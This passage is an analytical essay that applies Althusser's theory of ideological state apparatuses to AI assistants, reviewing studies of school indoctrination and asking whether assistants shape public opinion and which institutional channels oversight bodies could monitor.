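# Althusser's ideological state apparatuses and the influence of AI assistants on public opinion: which institutional channels to monitor

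## Althusser's account of how institutions reproduce consent

An ideological state apparatus (ISA) is an institution, public or private, that helps maintain a social order mainly by shaping people's beliefs and habits. The term comes from the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser (1918–1990), who counted schools, churches, families, political parties and the press among these institutions in his essay *Ideology and Ideological State Apparatuses* (1970). He distinguished them from the army, the police and the courts, which work mainly by force. Althusser was trying to explain why people who gain little from a social order mostly continue to accept it even when no one is forcing them to.

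AI assistants are general-purpose conversational products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People now ask assistants questions they might once have taken to a teacher, a newspaper, a priest or a parent, such as what caused a war, whether an employer may refuse a holiday, or what a party stands for. An oversight body might use Althusser's theory to decide where to look for the influence of assistants on public opinion, but it would watch the wrong places if he was wrong about schools and churches.

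A few companies hold most of the very large audience for AI assistants. By late September 2026, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. That may overstate the number of distinct people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two devices could count twice. The analytics firm Sensor Tower uses the same method for every app. Its estimates for May 2026, also reported by The News in Data, were about 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said people spend four times as much time in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined,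 but it also gave that ratio for the next-largest app alone. Both can be true only if the remaining apps get very little use, so the ratio is best treated as approximate.

Little of this use looks political. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 study, reports that three-quarters of conversations concern practical guidance, information or writing, and that about half of all messages ask for advice or information rather than a finished piece of work. On Althusser's account, such use could still shape consent, because his essay argues, starting from economics, that consent is formed through ordinary, useful instruction.

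### Why production needs schools

Althusser builds on a remark in one of Marx's letters that a society which used up its materials, machines and workers without replacing them would not last a year. He uses "reproduction" to mean the continual renewal of what a society needs to keep producing. It covers both the productive forces (materials, equipment and workers) and the relations of production (who owns, who works for whom and on what terms).

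Althusser starts from materials, which are an easier case than workers. In his example, Mr X spins woollen yarn. He needs fleece from an Australian sheep farmer and machines from a heavy engineer, who both have suppliers of their own, and so on without end. Nobody could find this chain in the accounts of Mr X's mill. Only someone who looks at the economy as a whole can see it, and Althusser wants the reader to look at workers in the same way.

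The firm's accounts show wages, which pay for food, housing and clothes, and for bringing up the children who will be the next workers. How much workers need depends on history and past fights over pay and hours as well as biology (Marx thought English workers needed beer and French workers needed wine). Workers also need different skills for different jobs. Slaves and serfs learned their work on the spot, but Althusser argues that under capitalism more and more of this training takes place in schools, outside the firm.

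Schools teach children to read, write and add, along with some science or literature, and the teaching differs for future manual workers, technicians, engineers and managers. Children also learn how people in their future positions ought to behave. Future workers learn to respect the division of labour and their own place in it. Future managers learn how to talk to workers, by which Althusser means how to give them orders. He calls these lessons in behaviour the ruling ideology, meaning the outlook of the class that holds state power.

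Althusser insists that schools teach know-how "in forms which ensure subjection to the ruling ideology", so a pupil cannot learn arithmetic without also absorbing that ideology. On this view, asking an AI assistant for help with a job application matters as much as asking it about an election, because the help conveys some picture of a good applicant. Althusser supports his strong claim with little more than an appeal to what everyone remembers of school. He leaves open the empirical question of whether schools do produce this kind of acceptance.

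### Force and ideology

Marxists before Althusser often pictured society as a building, with the economy as the foundation and law, the state and ideas as the floors above. Althusser keeps this picture but considers it only descriptive, because it shows which floor rests on which without explaining what the upper floors do. He proposes asking what each institution contributes to reproduction.

Althusser begins with the state, which Marx and Lenin had treated as a machine of repression made up of the government, the administration, the army, the police, the courts and the prisons. He calls this the repressive state apparatus. He distinguishes it from state power, which classes fight to hold, because an apparatus can survive a change in who holds power, as much of the old Russian state machinery did after the revolution of 1917. The classical account had no place for institutions that secure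 acceptance without relying on force. Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, had suggested in his prison writings that the state includes churches, schools and trade unions, but he left only fragmentary notes. Althusser's concept of ideological state apparatuses (ISAs) is his attempt to develop that suggestion into a system.

Althusser lists eight of them, in no particular order, and says that others will have to test and correct the list:

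- religious (the various churches)
- educational (public and private schools)
- family
- legal
- political (the political system, including the parties)
- trade-union
- communications (press, radio and television)
- cultural (literature, the arts, sport)

Althusser qualifies two of the entries in footnotes. The family forms beliefs, but it also feeds and raises the next generation of workers. Law is both a repressive and an ideological apparatus, because courts punish people and legal ideas shape what they regard as fair.

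Althusser distinguishes the ISAs from the repressive apparatus in three ways. The repressive apparatus is one organised whole under a single command, whereas the ISAs are many and have no visible head. The repressive apparatus is entirely public, while churches, parties, unions, families and most newspapers are private. Finally, the repressive apparatus works mainly by violence and the ISAs mainly by ideology. Every apparatus uses both, he adds, since armies and police forces need shared values to hold together, and schools and churches punish and expel people. He offers no way to measure the proportion, so classifying borderline cases requires judgement.

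Althusser classifies institutions by function rather than ownership, so he can count a family or a private newspaper as part of the state. He anticipates the objection that these institutions are private and replies, crediting Gramsci, that the law draws the line between public and private, and that the state stands above that law. For him, "what matters is how they function". A church school and a state school perform the same function if they send the same sort of pupil into the same sort of job with the same attitudes. This is probably the most useful step in the essay for anyone who wants to apply the theory to private companies' products. However, it requires someone to show that an institution performs the function, and Althusser says only that a reasonably thorough analysis of any ISA would prove it.

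In Althusser's theory, the ruling ideology keeps the many separate institutions from working against one another. The class in power can give orders to soldiers but not, in the same way, to priests, editors and parents, so it influences them through an outlook they already share. Althusser describes a division of labour in which the repressive apparatus provides a "shield" and the ISAs, behind it, are mainly responsible for renewing the relations of production. He calls the harmony between them sometimes "teeth-gritting". He adds that he knows of no class that has held state power for long without also dominating the ISAs, and gives one proof, Lenin's anxious efforts to remake Russian schools after the revolution. A footnote mentions that Lenin's widow, Krupskaya, regarded those efforts as a failure. The example is therefore better evidence of what Lenin feared than of what holding power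 requires.

### Why the school comes first

Althusser thinks the historical record rules out parliament and elections as the institutions that do most to keep a capitalist democracy going, though many people would name them. The French propertied class did well under two empires, two kinds of monarchy and de Gaulle's presidency. The English propertied class shared power with the aristocracy for a long time. In Germany, the same class rose behind Bismarck and the Prussian landowners, passed through the Weimar Republic and then entrusted itself to Nazism. If a class can keep its position while political systems change, the political system is unlikely to be what secures that position.

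Althusser's own candidate for the dominant apparatus is the school, which he compares to the Church in the Middle Ages. The Church then ran education and much of communication and culture as well as worship. He thinks this explains why the great ideological struggles from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century were over religion and the clergy, and why the French Revolution confiscated Church wealth and put the clergy under a civil constitution. Through the nineteenth century, landowners and industrialists fought over who would take up the Church's former functions, above all in the schools. The school eventually replaced the Church as the institution that works alongside the family. Althusser calls this thesis precarious but gives reasons for it.

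Althusser considers the school the dominant ideological state apparatus (ISA) partly because of its audience. No other ISA has every child in the country, compulsorily and free of charge, for eight hours a day, five or six days a week, at the age when people are easiest to influence. The school also sorts children into different kinds of work. At around sixteen, a large group leaves for the factory or the farm. Others stay longer and become technicians, clerks and junior managers, while a small remainder go on to become executives, officers, politicians and intellectuals. Althusser says each group leaves with the outlook that suits its job, such as modesty and resignation for some, and confidence and the habit of command for others. He is describing France in the 1960s, and school hours and leaving ages vary elsewhere, but his argument depends only on attendance being compulsory and nearly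 universal.

The other reason is the school's reputation as a place free of ideology, where teachers respect the conscience of the child. Althusser thinks this reputation is itself part of the ruling ideology and is why hardly anyone notices what schools do. Ideology is harder to recognise in a grammar lesson than in a sermon or a party broadcast. Most teachers, he says, have no idea of the work the system makes them do, and their devotion strengthens the school's good name. He apologises to the few who try to turn their lessons against the system and calls them "a kind of hero".

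Althusser's account does not require anyone to lie. He rejects the old explanation of religion as falsehoods that priests and despots invented to keep people obedient, and he explains the school without conspirators too. An investigator who looked only for bad intentions would therefore miss what he describes. The theory is also hard to refute because it does not depend on intentions. A sincere and fair-minded teacher counts as evidence for it just as a cynical one would. Its observable parts can still be tested. For any institution or AI assistant, an investigator can establish whether the audience is free to leave and whether people take the source to be neutral, without first settling whether the ruling class has an ideology.

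### Conflict inside the institutions

Althusser's theory allows for the ISAs to fail. Each has what he calls relative autonomy, a limited independence that leaves room for conflict inside it, so classes fight within the ISAs as well as for control of them. A class that has just taken power can replace the generals much faster than the clergy, the professors and the newspapers, and the previous ruling class may hold strong positions among these for a long time. Workers and others at the bottom also find opportunities in the ISAs, either by using an institution's own contradictions against it or by winning posts within it.

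Althusser finished the main text in April 1969. A year later he added a postscript in which he calls his own theses abstract and partly revises them. He stresses that schools only contribute to reproduction, and that production itself completes the training of workers and assigns them their posts. He also argues that a class that has seized the state must still install its outlook in schools, churches and the press for it to become the ruling ideology. The class faces resistance from the old rulers first and from the exploited afterwards, and the struggle does not end. He holds that ideologies originate in the social classes rather than in the ISAs, and that they come from how people live and work and from what they have learned in earlier conflicts.

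This changes what an observer should expect to see. Schools and newspapers that contradict one another are no embarrassment to the theory. A new history syllabus may record who is winning an argument for the moment, and need not be the product of anyone's plan. And a body that watched only institutions would see where outlooks meet and compete while missing where they come from. A reader can doubt that classes are the source of every ideology, as plenty of non-Marxists do, and still keep the distinction between the origin of an outlook and the institution that passes it on. (The rest of the essay deals with interpellation, Althusser's word for addressing people so that they recognise themselves in a role and act it out freely.)

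With an assistant that distinction is fairly concrete, because separate organisations often do the two jobs.

### How developers build and run an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, divides AI development into stages, from collecting data to updating a product already in use. Decisions at every stage affect the answer a pupil gets when asking an assistant why the French Revolution happened.

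Developers first gather text from across the internet and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. They then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model. At this stage, the model's answers about 1789, for example, depend on what people have written about 1789, in which languages, and how much of that writing passed the filters. The balance of the text seems to affect the answers. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, and they note that most training data comes from Western sources. The study measured knowledge, not opinion, but a model that has little information about a country is poorly equipped to report what people there think.

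Post-training sets how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that human raters prefer and penalise ones they dislike. They also reward correct results in mathematics and coding, which a program can check, but no program can check an account of the causes of a revolution. Answers to questions like the pupil's therefore depend largely on the examples, the raters and their guidelines. At this stage, a developer can decide whether the assistant gives one interpretation, sets out several or declines to take a side.

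GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and links to other software. Web retrieval and the system prompt matter a good deal for contested questions. When the assistant looks up pages before it replies, the answer depends partly on which publishers it can reach and how a search tool ranks them that day. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company or institution running the assistant, usually unseen by the user. An operator can rewrite it in an afternoon, whereas pretraining a model takes months.

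The developer may then offer the product to the public through its own app, or another organisation may rent access to the model and build a product on it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model. A school district, a broadcaster or a ministry can do the same. Developers also keep adjusting a product after release by training it further and connecting it to databases of recent facts. An audit, which is a systematic test of an assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions, therefore goes out of date and needs repeating.

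An input channel is an institution or process that shapes what an assistant says. A delivery channel is an institution that puts an assistant in front of people and sets what they use it for. Both are involved when the pupil asks the assistant a question.

| Stage | Who decides | Effect on the pupil's answer | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and pretraining | Writers and publishers of the text; the developer that filters it | Which accounts of the Revolution the model has learned | Input |
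| Post-training | The developer and its raters | One interpretation, several or none | Input |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the assistant | Tone, permitted topics, any required viewpoint | Input |
| Web retrieval | Search tools; publishers that allow access | Which current pages the answer draws on | Input |
| Deployment | A school, employer, agency, publisher or app company | Whether the pupil uses this assistant, and for which task | Delivery |

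In Althusser's account, the school both shaped what was taught and supplied the audience for it, since the state set the syllabus and the law required children to attend. With AI assistants, different institutions can perform these two functions. A school can supply a compulsory audience for answers it had no part in shaping, while the company that shaped them has no power to make anyone attend. Althusser's argument about the captive audience applies to how the answers reach people, while his argument about the ruling ideology applies mostly to how they are shaped.

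The way an assistant is delivered also determines what people discuss with it, because it mostly responds only when asked. Without any change to the model's training, a teacher who tells a class of thirty to use the assistant for an essay on the Revolution starts thirty conversations about revolution, property and the Church that the pupils would probably never have begun themselves.

Outsiders can find out more about delivery channels than about input channels. When a public school uses an assistant, an inspector can ask to see the contracts, timetables and assignments. On the input side, Bengio and colleagues find that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies build, test and safeguard the most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. An institution can also be both kinds of channel. A newspaper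 is an input channel if its articles end up in training data, and also a delivery channel if it puts a chatbot on its own site. A school that writes the system prompt for its pupils' assistant is also both.

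## Whether schools and other institutions produce compliance

Althusser claims that schools and similar institutions change what people believe, that these beliefs favour whoever holds power, and that the social order lasts because people hold them. Each claim could be true without the next. A school might persuade its pupils of things that don't benefit those in power, and a regime might win over most of its young people but still collapse after losing a war.

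Researchers have good evidence on whether schooling changes beliefs, and some evidence on who benefits from those changes. Much of this evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a law or an official timetable happens to give similar people different schooling. Researchers have much less evidence on whether beliefs sustain a social order, and the debate on that question still relies mostly on argument.

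### How far schooling changes beliefs

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced a new high-school Politics course with the stated aim of shaping pupils' outlook. Provinces adopted it in different years, and only for pupils entering high school, so pupils in the same province who started a year apart could study entirely different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had taken the old course and some the new one.

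Students from one province may be more trusting than students from another, and younger students may differ from older ones everywhere. To remove both differences, the researchers treat each answer as a sum:

answer = cohort effect + province effect + β × (new course) + individual variation

Here β is the change due only to the new course. A local earthquake or a change of governor would distort β only if it affected one school year but not the next.

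The course moved attitudes on government, democracy and markets in the intended direction by 10–20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Students who took it trusted officials more, thought bribery rarer, considered China more democratic and were warier of unrestrained markets. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, which suggests that the content of the books caused the other changes. The course had no statistically significant effect on national identity, and views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended.

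A shift of 15% of an SD would take a student from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 56th. Cantoni and colleagues also calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who came to hold a view because of the course, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across their questions was 8%, though the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of them. They consider this large compared with the roughly 3–8% that earlier work found for Fox News. It is still a modest effect for three years of compulsory lessons with an exam at the end. Because the old course was also political, the study measures the effect of changing the message and leaves out the effect of whatever the two courses had in common.

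Althusser thought the school's reputation for neutrality helped hide its ideological role. The Chinese students had good reason to know that the Communist Party had a political interest in their textbooks, and they could find other views online, but the course influenced them anyway. A reputation for neutrality may help an institution persuade people, but it does not seem necessary.

The Nazi regime went much further, and its effects lasted much longer. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans born in different decades. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to all three questions asked only about Jews. In the other birth cohorts, 3.6% met this test, and the share among people born in the 1930s was 5.8 percentage points higher after adjusting for education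 and other characteristics. On a broader seven-point scale, the 1930s cohort scored 0.35 points higher, or about 30% of a standard deviation. The youngest of this cohort were six when the regime fell, more than half a century before the surveys.

Voigtländer and Voth attribute most of this to schools and the Hitler Youth, partly by elimination. Towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members showed no extra rise in anti-Semitism among the people who grew up under the regime. But schools and youth organisations reached children everywhere, so the researchers could not compare towns with and without them. People born in the 1930s also went through bombing, defeat and occupation as children. The surveys clearly show that this generation differs from others, but they are weaker evidence of how much the classroom contributed to the difference.

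The effect was strongest in places that had voted heavily for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, where the schools confirmed what many adults already thought. Something similar may happen in China. *Family Matters*, a study of political education there, argues that indoctrination works only on people whose parents have connections to political patronage, because these people have already picked up a bias towards the regime at home. If so, the average effect among the Peking University students may combine a larger effect on some with none on the rest. Althusser treated the school and the family as partners, but these results suggest that families can also block what schools teach.

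Indoctrination can also fade or backfire. In East Germany, state schooling reduced support for democratic capitalism and for reunification with the West, but three decades later the effect remained only among men, according to UC Davis' *Assistant Professor Hanno Hilbig publishes on gendered legacies of authoritarian indoctrination*. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools to assimilate the children of immigrants. The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka found that the affected children were later more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their own children German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

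### Whom the beliefs favour

Rulers have often built schools in the hope of producing obedience. In *What Are Schools For?*, an interview about her history of mass education, Paglayan argues that states set up primary schools mainly to turn unruly children into adults who would respect the state and its laws. Most European and Latin American countries had enrolled the majority of their children before becoming democracies. Frederick II of Prussia, who made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, worried that village children who learned too much would run off to the cities to become clerks.

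This history supports Althusser's view of what schools were for, but not his view of whose aims they served. He tied the rise of schools to the needs of capitalism, but the rulers in Paglayan's account were often kings and landed oligarchs, and Britain industrialised decades before it expanded its schools. Her interviewer raised *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), in which the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued that American schools prepare children for their places in the workforce. Paglayan replied that this aim did become important, but only from about the middle of the twentieth century, when states added it to the older aim of political control.

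A reviewer in Education Next (2025) objects that most of her data come from Europe and Latin America and that her passages on the United States look selective. For example, she quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as a source of "peace and order" but leaves out his hope that they would also make citizens vigilant. The reviewer adds that reformers such as Frederick Douglass and Jane Addams campaigned for public schools, and thinks it unlikely that they all misunderstood what they were asking for.

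Rulers who want obedience may also fail to get it. In 1986 China raised compulsory schooling to nine years, and provinces adopted the law on different dates. It covered people who were 15 or younger when their province adopted it. *Educating for Growth, Breeding Skepticism* (De Vera, Garcia-Brazales and Lin, 2026) compares people the law covered with people who were too old. To estimate how an extra year of school changes an attitude, it divides the law's effect on that attitude by its effect on years of schooling. If the law added half a year of school on average and moved an attitude by 3% of a standard deviation, the estimated effect of a full year would be 6% of a standard deviation. The method assumes that the law changed attitudes only by keeping people in school.

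An extra year of school made people less willing to accept that prosperity requires a wider income gap, a belief the Chinese state had been using to justify rising inequality. The effect was 7% of a standard deviation. The extra year also made people more concerned about government corruption, by 5% of a standard deviation. De Vera and colleagues think this is partly because schooling got people into better jobs, where they were more likely to run into barriers that effort and talent could not overcome.

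The two Chinese results are compatible because Cantoni and colleagues studied a change in what schools taught, while De Vera and colleagues studied a change in how long people stayed in school. A government can apparently improve its standing by rewriting a textbook and damage it by keeping pupils in class longer. This fits poorly with Althusser's view that long, compulsory attendance was one of the school's main strengths as an instrument of the ruling class. But the extra schooling also made people 4 percentage points less likely to support higher taxes on the wealthy to help the poor, apparently because they doubted that the state would use the money well. That suits the wealthy more than the state, a distinction Althusser's phrase "ruling class" does not make.

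Political indoctrination in schools may also reduce educational attainment and later participation in the labour force. In the mid-1950s, the Polish government removed it from schools and left the rest of the curriculum unchanged. Pupils who had less indoctrination were more likely to complete secondary and higher education, and more of them were in the labour force about fifty years later. Althusser held that schools teach skills and submission together. In Poland, at least, removing the overt political lessons did not harm pupils' skills and may have improved them.

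### Whether the order depends on belief

The Nazi and East German regimes both changed young people's beliefs, and some of those beliefs outlived the regimes. Yet the Nazi regime collapsed through military defeat and the East German regime after mass protests. Successful indoctrination is therefore not enough to preserve a political order, though it might still help.

The best available estimate of the new Politics course's effect on protest is indirect. In a separate survey of mainland Chinese adults with at least twelve years of schooling, each additional standard deviation of trust in local officials was associated with a 2-percentage-point lower chance of having joined a protest in the previous three years. The course raised this trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would mean a fall in protest participation of half a percentage point, or around a sixth of the roughly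 3% who had protested. Cantoni and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. People who trust officials may avoid protests for other reasons, and the students themselves showed no significant change in political behaviour.

Critics also doubt the theory's logic. Paul Hirst, a British social theorist, argued in *On Law and Ideology* (1979) that Althusser starts from what capitalism needs and then presents schools and churches as meeting that need. This is functionalism, which explains something by its useful effects. Capitalism may well need punctual workers, but that need doesn't explain how schools came to train them. People build schools and write timetables for their own reasons, and Althusser says little about who these people are or why they act.

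The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave functional explanation its best defence in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that a Marxist can have good grounds for a functional explanation before finding the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin, for example, could reasonably conclude that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, without knowing how this had come about. But the naturalists could compare many species, and it took Darwin to show that they were right. Althusser had no mechanism either, and he had only one detailed case, France.

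In Chile, bills to organise primary schools nationally failed in 1843 and 1849. In 1859 a civil war nearly overwhelmed the government. A month after it ended, President Manuel Montt told Congress that the disorder stemmed from popular ignorance and that creating a system of common schools was the most urgent task before it. Congress passed such a law in 1860. The government then built the most schools in Atacama, the mining province that had led the revolt, and far fewer in neighbouring Coquimbo, which also had mines but which the army had subdued quickly. The new schools taught Catholic doctrine, although the rebels had wanted the Church out of public affairs, so the government was hardly trying to please them.

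In this case the hope of a useful effect does explain the institution, because frightened politicians acted on that hope. But the explanation depends on deliberate planning, which Althusser wanted to do without. It also shows only why the state built the schools, not whether they prevented revolts.

The British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner made a more damaging case in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), arguing that subordinate groups have often not shared the dominant ideology. Medieval peasants, for example, had a weak grasp of Church doctrine, and Christian teaching on marriage and inheritance mattered more to landowning families, who had estates to keep together. Modern workers hold a mixture of views, some hostile to employers, and go to work because they need the wages. Marx had called this the "dull compulsion" of economic relations. If this compulsion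 is enough to keep people working, their compliance can be explained without reference to what schools teach them.

Althusser's defenders can reply that he was concerned with habits as well as opinions, so a worker who grumbles but arrives on time still fits the theory. But this reply makes the theory almost impossible to contradict, since any compliance would then count as an effect of ideology.

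Sincere and insincere compliance look alike until there is a crisis. In *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats*, De Juan, Haaß and Pierskalla draw on research into East Germany to argue that officials who only pretend to believe may refuse to help when the regime has to put down mass protests. This suggests that belief matters to a social order's survival, but mainly among the people who run and defend it. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner would probably accept this, since they thought the dominant ideology mainly influenced the dominant group.

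The sociologist Paul Willis found pupils who rejected the school's message but still ended up in the working-class jobs Althusser would have predicted. For *Learning to Labour* (1977), he followed twelve working-class boys in an industrial town in the English Midlands through the end of school and into their first jobs. The boys mocked their teachers and despised the pupils who obeyed them. They saw, fairly accurately, that qualifications would do little for most people like them. But they regarded office work as unmanly and manual work as proof of toughness, so they took factory jobs more or less willingly. Their culture came from their families, their friends and the shop floor, and the school had spent years trying to suppress it.

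Willis's study supports the claim that schooling helps to reproduce the division of labour, but undermines the claim that it does so by teaching submission. Althusser's theory can explain the boys' revolt as another way of filling factory jobs, but if obedience and defiance both lead to the same outcome, the theory no longer predicts how pupils will behave. The study also covered only twelve boys, who left school when factories were still hiring. The same attitudes would not have led them into manual jobs once those jobs had disappeared.

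Jacques Rancière's objection is as much political as scientific. He had been Althusser's student and contributed to *Reading Capital* (1965), but turned against Althusser after the revolts of May 1968. In *Althusser's Lesson* (1974), he charged that the theory divides people into masses who live in illusion and scholars who can explain the illusion to them. He argued that this protects the professor's authority, even though the theory is meant to criticise the school. He later spent years in the archives of French workers of the 1830s and 1840s who wrote poems, letters and newspapers after their shifts. He found that these workers understood their situation very well and did not need a philosopher to reveal it.

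Althusser could answer that he placed everyone inside ideology, himself included, and that his postscript traced ideologies to people's own experience of work and conflict. The Peking University students also show that people can be influenced without being blind. Even so, Rancière is right that anyone who studies influence on other people risks treating disagreement with the investigator as a sign of manipulation. More schooling made Chinese adults more critical of official claims, and a researcher who assumed they could not see their situation would have missed this.

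### Claims that can still be tested

None of this evidence establishes that a social order lasts because its institutions have shaped people to accept it. Four narrower claims are better supported, and an investigator could test each one on a school, a broadcaster or an AI assistant.

1. An institution that holds people's attention for a long time can move particular beliefs by a modest amount. The best test is to compare otherwise similar groups that an institution reaches at different times, as the Chinese textbook study did.
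2. The effect depends on what people already hear at home and around them, and it can backfire. Investigators therefore need to measure opinions beforehand and report results for separate groups as well as the average.
3. The change may or may not favour whoever controls the institution. Investigators should write down which beliefs would serve the controller before they look at the results, or almost any result will seem to fit.
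4. An institution can steer people into unequal positions without persuading them of anything. Testing this requires records of the courses, tasks and jobs people get, because a survey of opinions would miss it.

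## Whether an AI assistant is an ideological state apparatus

Althusser called his list of eight apparatuses provisional, which leaves room for a ninth. An AI assistant might be a new ISA, alongside schools and the press. It might instead be a tool that existing ISAs use, as schools use textbooks. Or it might be a commercial product that the concept does not fit.

How AI assistants are classified affects what a monitor should examine. If they are a new ISA, the monitor should test their answers and find out who decides what they say. If they are tools, it should visit the schools, newsrooms and offices that use them and ask who is required to do so and for what. If they are only products, consumer and competition regulators could do most of the monitoring by tracking prices, advertising and market shares.

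### The case for a new apparatus

The claim that assistants are a new ISA needs four premises:

1. Private institutions can be ISAs.
2. Assistants work mainly by forming beliefs and habits.
3. Their answers lean towards the ruling ideology.
4. By leaning that way, they help to reproduce the social order.

Premise 1 follows because Althusser classified institutions by function. He also thought the number of ISAs changes over time. In his account, publishing and the theatre began inside the medieval Church and gradually broke away, so a new apparatus could presumably form today.

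But Althusser describes ISAs as "distinct and specialized institutions", and an assistant is a product with very general uses. A newspaper is also a product, and the ISA in that case is the press, with its owners, editors and readers, rather than the printed sheet. By analogy, the candidate would be the AI companies together with their staff, rules and users. They could fit under communications, next to radio and television, without a ninth entry on Althusser's list. Yet assistants also help with homework, draft letters and give advice about marriages, so their range looks more like the medieval Church's than radio's. Unlike the AI companies, though, the Church had parishes, courts and tithes to hold its audience.

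Premise 2 looks easy to satisfy, because an assistant can refuse a request and a company can close an account, but neither can use much force. However, even a cookery book would pass Althusser's test, which separates churches from armies but not institutions that form beliefs from things that merely inform. Experiments in which conversations with assistants changed people's opinions are better support, although they show only what happens once a conversation on the topic has begun.

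Most adults can also close the app, whereas a child can't leave school. Assistants could still count as ISAs, since Althusser's list includes newspapers, parties and sport, which people choose for themselves. But compulsory attendance was one of his main reasons for ranking the school above the other ISAs, so an assistant that people use voluntarily would be a fairly minor apparatus until a school or an employer made them use it.

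Users can also steer the answers, far more easily than pupils can steer a teacher. In *Structured Like a Language Model*, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) interviewed chatbots built on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and argued that prompting can redirect a model towards the user's own commitments. *AI Literacy* (2026) recommends doing this deliberately and calls it "counter-prompting". The user asks for the dominant view of a controversy, then a dissenting view, and then the perspectives missing from the training data.

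Counter-prompting probably helps people who already suspect that an answer is partial. It does little for someone who accepts the first answer, the case that would worry Althusser. The last step is also weak evidence of what is missing, because the model's reply depends on the same training.

### Whose ideology the answers carry

Premise 3 depends on what the ruling ideology contains, which Althusser describes only loosely. He mentions nationalism, liberalism, moralism and a humanism with roots in Greece and Rome. An assistant's answers could be strongly liberal but hardly nationalist, and he offers no way to combine these into an overall judgment.

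Without a clearer definition, the same finding can support or undermine the premise. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found that ChatGPT's values differ from those of the average American. This supports the premise if the ruling class also differs from the average, but counts against it if the average American has absorbed the ruling ideology.

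Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, expects AI companies to train their models to favour capitalism because nearly all of them seek profit. He also retrained GPT-2, a small early model, on Trotskyist writings and measured how far apart it placed certain words. The distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345, while the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385.

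He picked these pairs by hand, but they do illustrate how political text can change a model's associations. Whether commercial training has a capitalist effect is a separate question, which his method for grading models can't answer. He uses other models as judges and acknowledges that they detect only departures from a "standard bias". If all the judges share the dominant ideology, they will rate answers that express it as neutral.

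Competing suppliers pose another difficulty. Kronlund-Drouault himself treats xAI's Grok as an exception, since Elon Musk created it to oppose models he considered too "woke". *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models describe many political figures. The models' stances varied with the language of the prompt and, apparently, with the developers' design choices. Even models from the same geopolitical bloc differed.

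Defenders of the premise can reply that a few companies hold most of the audience. This shows that those companies could shift opinion on a large scale, but not that they would all shift it in the same direction. Rival products also share the chatbot form, and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Venkit, Gautam and Ghosh, 2026) argues that the industry's convergence on it is not a neutral choice. A stronger reply is that the companies train on much of the same text. *Latent-surrealism* (2026), a paper on AI-generated art, describes them as selling tools built from decades of knowledge that people had shared openly online. Training on the same text could give rival models a similar lean without any of the companies choosing it.

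But such a lean need not favour the owners' own ruling class. In a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, Claude would write a pamphlet critical of President Trump or King Charles III, but declined to do the same for Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader (Fortune, 2026). Claude protected foreign rulers who restrict speech, whereas a simple reading of Althusser implies that an American company's product would protect American rulers. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, attributes this kind of pattern in American models to training data and safety mechanisms.

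Althusser's theory could accommodate much of this disagreement. He compares the ISAs to a concert with a single score, occasionally disturbed by contradictions. To make that claim testable, his defenders would have to specify in advance the points on which all suppliers should agree. On his theory, these would concern property and work more than gender or immigration. They might include the idea that shareholders may own a factory, or that a good employee follows a manager's instructions. If Grok, Claude and the leading Chinese models all presented such ideas as obvious, premise 3 would gain some support.

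Owners also clash with governments. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) describes two official attempts to control what models produce. In July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that incorporate ideas such as critical race theory. A Chinese technical committee requires generative models to avoid content that violates the country's "core socialist values".

These conflicts weaken the theory less than they might seem to. Althusser's ruling class is wider than the government of the day, so a company can fight a president while agreeing with him about property. He also thought the repressive apparatus provides a "shield" for the ISAs, which includes administrative orders and censorship. The Chinese rule fits that description more closely than the American order, which is a condition set by a buyer, though the effect may be much the same for a company that depends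 on government contracts.

### The assistant as a tool or a product

Premise 4 has the least support. The evidence that schools hold a social order together is thin, and AI assistants came into wide use only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It is too early to know whether a generation that grew up with assistants accepts its place at work more readily.

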